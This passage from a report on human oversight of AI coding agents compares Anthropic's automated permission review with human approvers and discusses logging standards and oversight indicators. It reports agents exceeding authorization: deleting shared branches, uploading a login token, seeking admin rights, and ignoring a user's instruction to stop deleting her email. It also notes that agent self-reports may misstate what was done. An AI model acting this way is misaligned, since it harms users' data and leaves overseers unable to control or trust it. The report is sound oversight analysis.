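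Testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and testers refused 6 that auto mode had allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, so this kind of human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode.

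The experiment is good evidence that people overlook a rare dangerous command among many routine ones, but weaker evidence about people working on their own projects, where a mistake would have consequences for them. It also doesn't compare how many harmless commands each side blocked. In March, Anthropic had measured this separately for auto mode, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work.

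In the March results, auto mode did less well on real mistakes. It let through 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic had collected in which the agent went beyond what an employee had authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewing model detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who asks for a "clean up" hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite a shared project's history. Anthropic wrote that auto mode does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high, and in August it still advised users to check such changes themselves.

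Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June. A model judged how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people who follow Anthropic's advice use manual approval for riskier work, which would make manual approval look worse than it is.

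Anthropic doesn't report how often the system flags each kind of session, and those rates could change the ranking. Suppose it flags 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 3 in 1,000 automatic ones. Serious unrequested harm would then appear in 6.3 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 7.2 of every 100,000 automatic ones.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the test results because it sells Claude Code and advertises that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes. Outside firms ran some of the tests, which reduces the risk of bias, but Anthropic commissioned those tests and chose what to publish.

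Independent reactions to auto mode have been mixed. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wants more independent confirmation, especially for attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests, found a considerably higher miss rate than Anthropic reported.

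People did much better in another experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. When a model approved routine actions and passed the rest, including all seven, to the participants, they blocked 53.9%, so fewer prompts evidently didn't make them more careful.

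A third group wrote their own rules in advance and blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They had mostly chosen "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. All three groups reported a lot of control, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

The gap between 13.6% and 59.6% is probably due largely to differences in the tasks. In Yan's experiment, more than a third of the actions were excessive and every prompt described the action in plain language, whereas Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Unclear prompts also cause problems in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt contained too little information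 for an informed decision (some reports involved both).

AESIA recommends that a person approve each action of a high-risk system. Anthropic argues against such rules because they create friction without necessarily making anything safer, and would rather focus on whether people are in a position to intervene when it matters. The experiments mostly support Anthropic where an agent takes hundreds of small actions. But Anthropic's alternative is harder for a regulator to check than the existence of an approval step, because it takes drills to find out whether people are in a position to intervene. Unless those drills are mandatory, the alternative could result in no oversight at all.

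An operator that switches to automated review also needs new indicators. Users no longer see most approval prompts, so the approval rate no longer measures the same thing. Actions that a model blocks don't count as human interventions, so the operator should report the two separately.

### Incidents that people discovered late

Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and didn't stop when she told it to. Nothing enforced her instructions. A program outside the agent could have checked that she had confirmed each deletion and raised an alarm at the first unconfirmed one. The equivalent check for the refund shop is to list refunds above 100 euros that the second clerk didn't approve. This list should always be empty.

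Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In an example it adapted from the log in March 2026, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent tried to delete branches on the shared server. Similar cases in the log include one in which the agent did delete shared branches and another in which it uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. Some of the 52 actions in Anthropic's test set were discovered only when someone flagged them afterwards.

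The agent's own summary is of limited use, because an agent that misunderstood the request will probably report that it did what the user wanted. A better record is an automatic notice to the owner whenever the agent deletes something, since the owner is most likely to recognize a mistake. Even basic records are rare, as only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said that they log or audit what their agents do.

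Near misses can reveal a problem before it causes damage. Anthropic reports that its agent, when asked to set up read-only access to billing data, tried to use a role with full administrative control, and auto mode blocked it. An operator can turn such a case into a new drill by planting a similar request and checking whether a person notices. But a list of near misses contains only what a safeguard caught, so a short list can mean either that the agent behaves well or that the safeguard misses problems.

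### The draft European standard on logging

The European standards bodies are working on rules for such records. In May 2026, CEN opened the public enquiry on prEN 18229-1, which now covers only logging. It belongs to the same series as DIN's draft on human oversight. CEN plans to publish the standard in May 2027.

Under the draft, an AI system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people identify situations in which the system could present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, monitor the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation in use. Events include changes in the system's inputs, performance, security status and data quality. The definition also covers an expected change that doesn't happen, such as when an agent keeps working after the overseer presses "pause".

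The provider has to decide how much detail is appropriate for the logs. They should allow an authority or the provider to reconstruct how the system was functioning, and to verify that it was still operating as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. A fixed limit of 30 days would be too short for harm that people typically discover after a year. The draft has a separate clause for remote biometric identification, which covers recording who was involved in reviewing results.

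These rules would be a useful but incomplete model for the refund agent. The draft defines harm as injury to health or interference with fundamental rights, so an ordinary overpayment probably wouldn't count. A log of the system's states also can't show whether the overseer looked at a refund. The shop should also record when each refund appeared on the screen, when the overseer opened it, what they did and how many emails were waiting. Because these records would track employees closely, the shop should limit who can read them and for what purpose.

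### When to evaluate again

The draft follows the AI Act in defining a substantial modification as a change to the system that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or intended purpose. This is too narrow to be the only trigger for a new evaluation of controllability, because controllability can decline without any change to the system, for example if overseers gradually stop opening orders.

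Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, so the shop can decide in advance which change calls for which test.

| What has happened | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The developer updates the model or its instructions | The function tests, and a trial that includes the new version's typical mistakes |
| The payment service or the overseer's screen changes | Every control in every state, and several timed drills |
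| The agent handles more than 120 refunds an hour, or a new kind of request exceeds a tenth of the total | The timed drills and the error-detection trial, with the new workload |
| Half of the overseers are new | The error-detection trial with the new staff |
| The agent nearly causes a loss in a way that nobody had foreseen | The review of the list of states, and a drill based on the case |
| Overseers catch fewer than 20 of the last 30 planted refunds | Interviews about each miss, then the tests that cover the causes |

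The last row assumes that the shop keeps planting three wrong refunds a week, as it did in the pilot. If the overseers' true success rate stays at 80%, they have less than a 3% chance of falling below 20 out of 30. If it drops to 60%, the chance is 71%. Collecting 30 cases takes ten weeks, so the shop might plant more after an update. If it checks the last 30 cases every week instead of every ten weeks, it will get more false alarms.

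A developer can update a model without telling the shop, so the log should include the version number. The shop could also rerun the same 50 old requests every night, with payments switched off, and investigate if the decisions suddenly differ.

### When people start to aim at an indicator

Any of these indicators can become less useful once people have a reason to improve it, as Goodhart's law predicts. If the shop required overseers to refuse at least 3% of refunds, an overseer could meet the target by refusing 30 harmless refunds in 1,000. If it rewarded short stopping times, overseers might pause the agent at every alert and keep customers waiting.

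Pairing indicators, such as missed refunds and needless stops, makes the results harder to game. Someone outside the team should choose which test refunds to plant and change them every month. Using the results to repair screens and adjust workloads instead of ranking employees also helps, because people then have less reason to hide a mistake or a near miss.

The shop should still check periodically whether each indicator agrees with an outcome that overseers can't easily influence, such as the losses it finds by comparing payments with orders. Suppose the share of planted refunds that overseers catch rises from 80% to 95% over three months, but the number of wrong refunds and the money lost on them stay the same. The overseers have probably learned to recognize the planted ones. The shop should then discard the 95% figure, plant different mistakes and start a new series of measurements.
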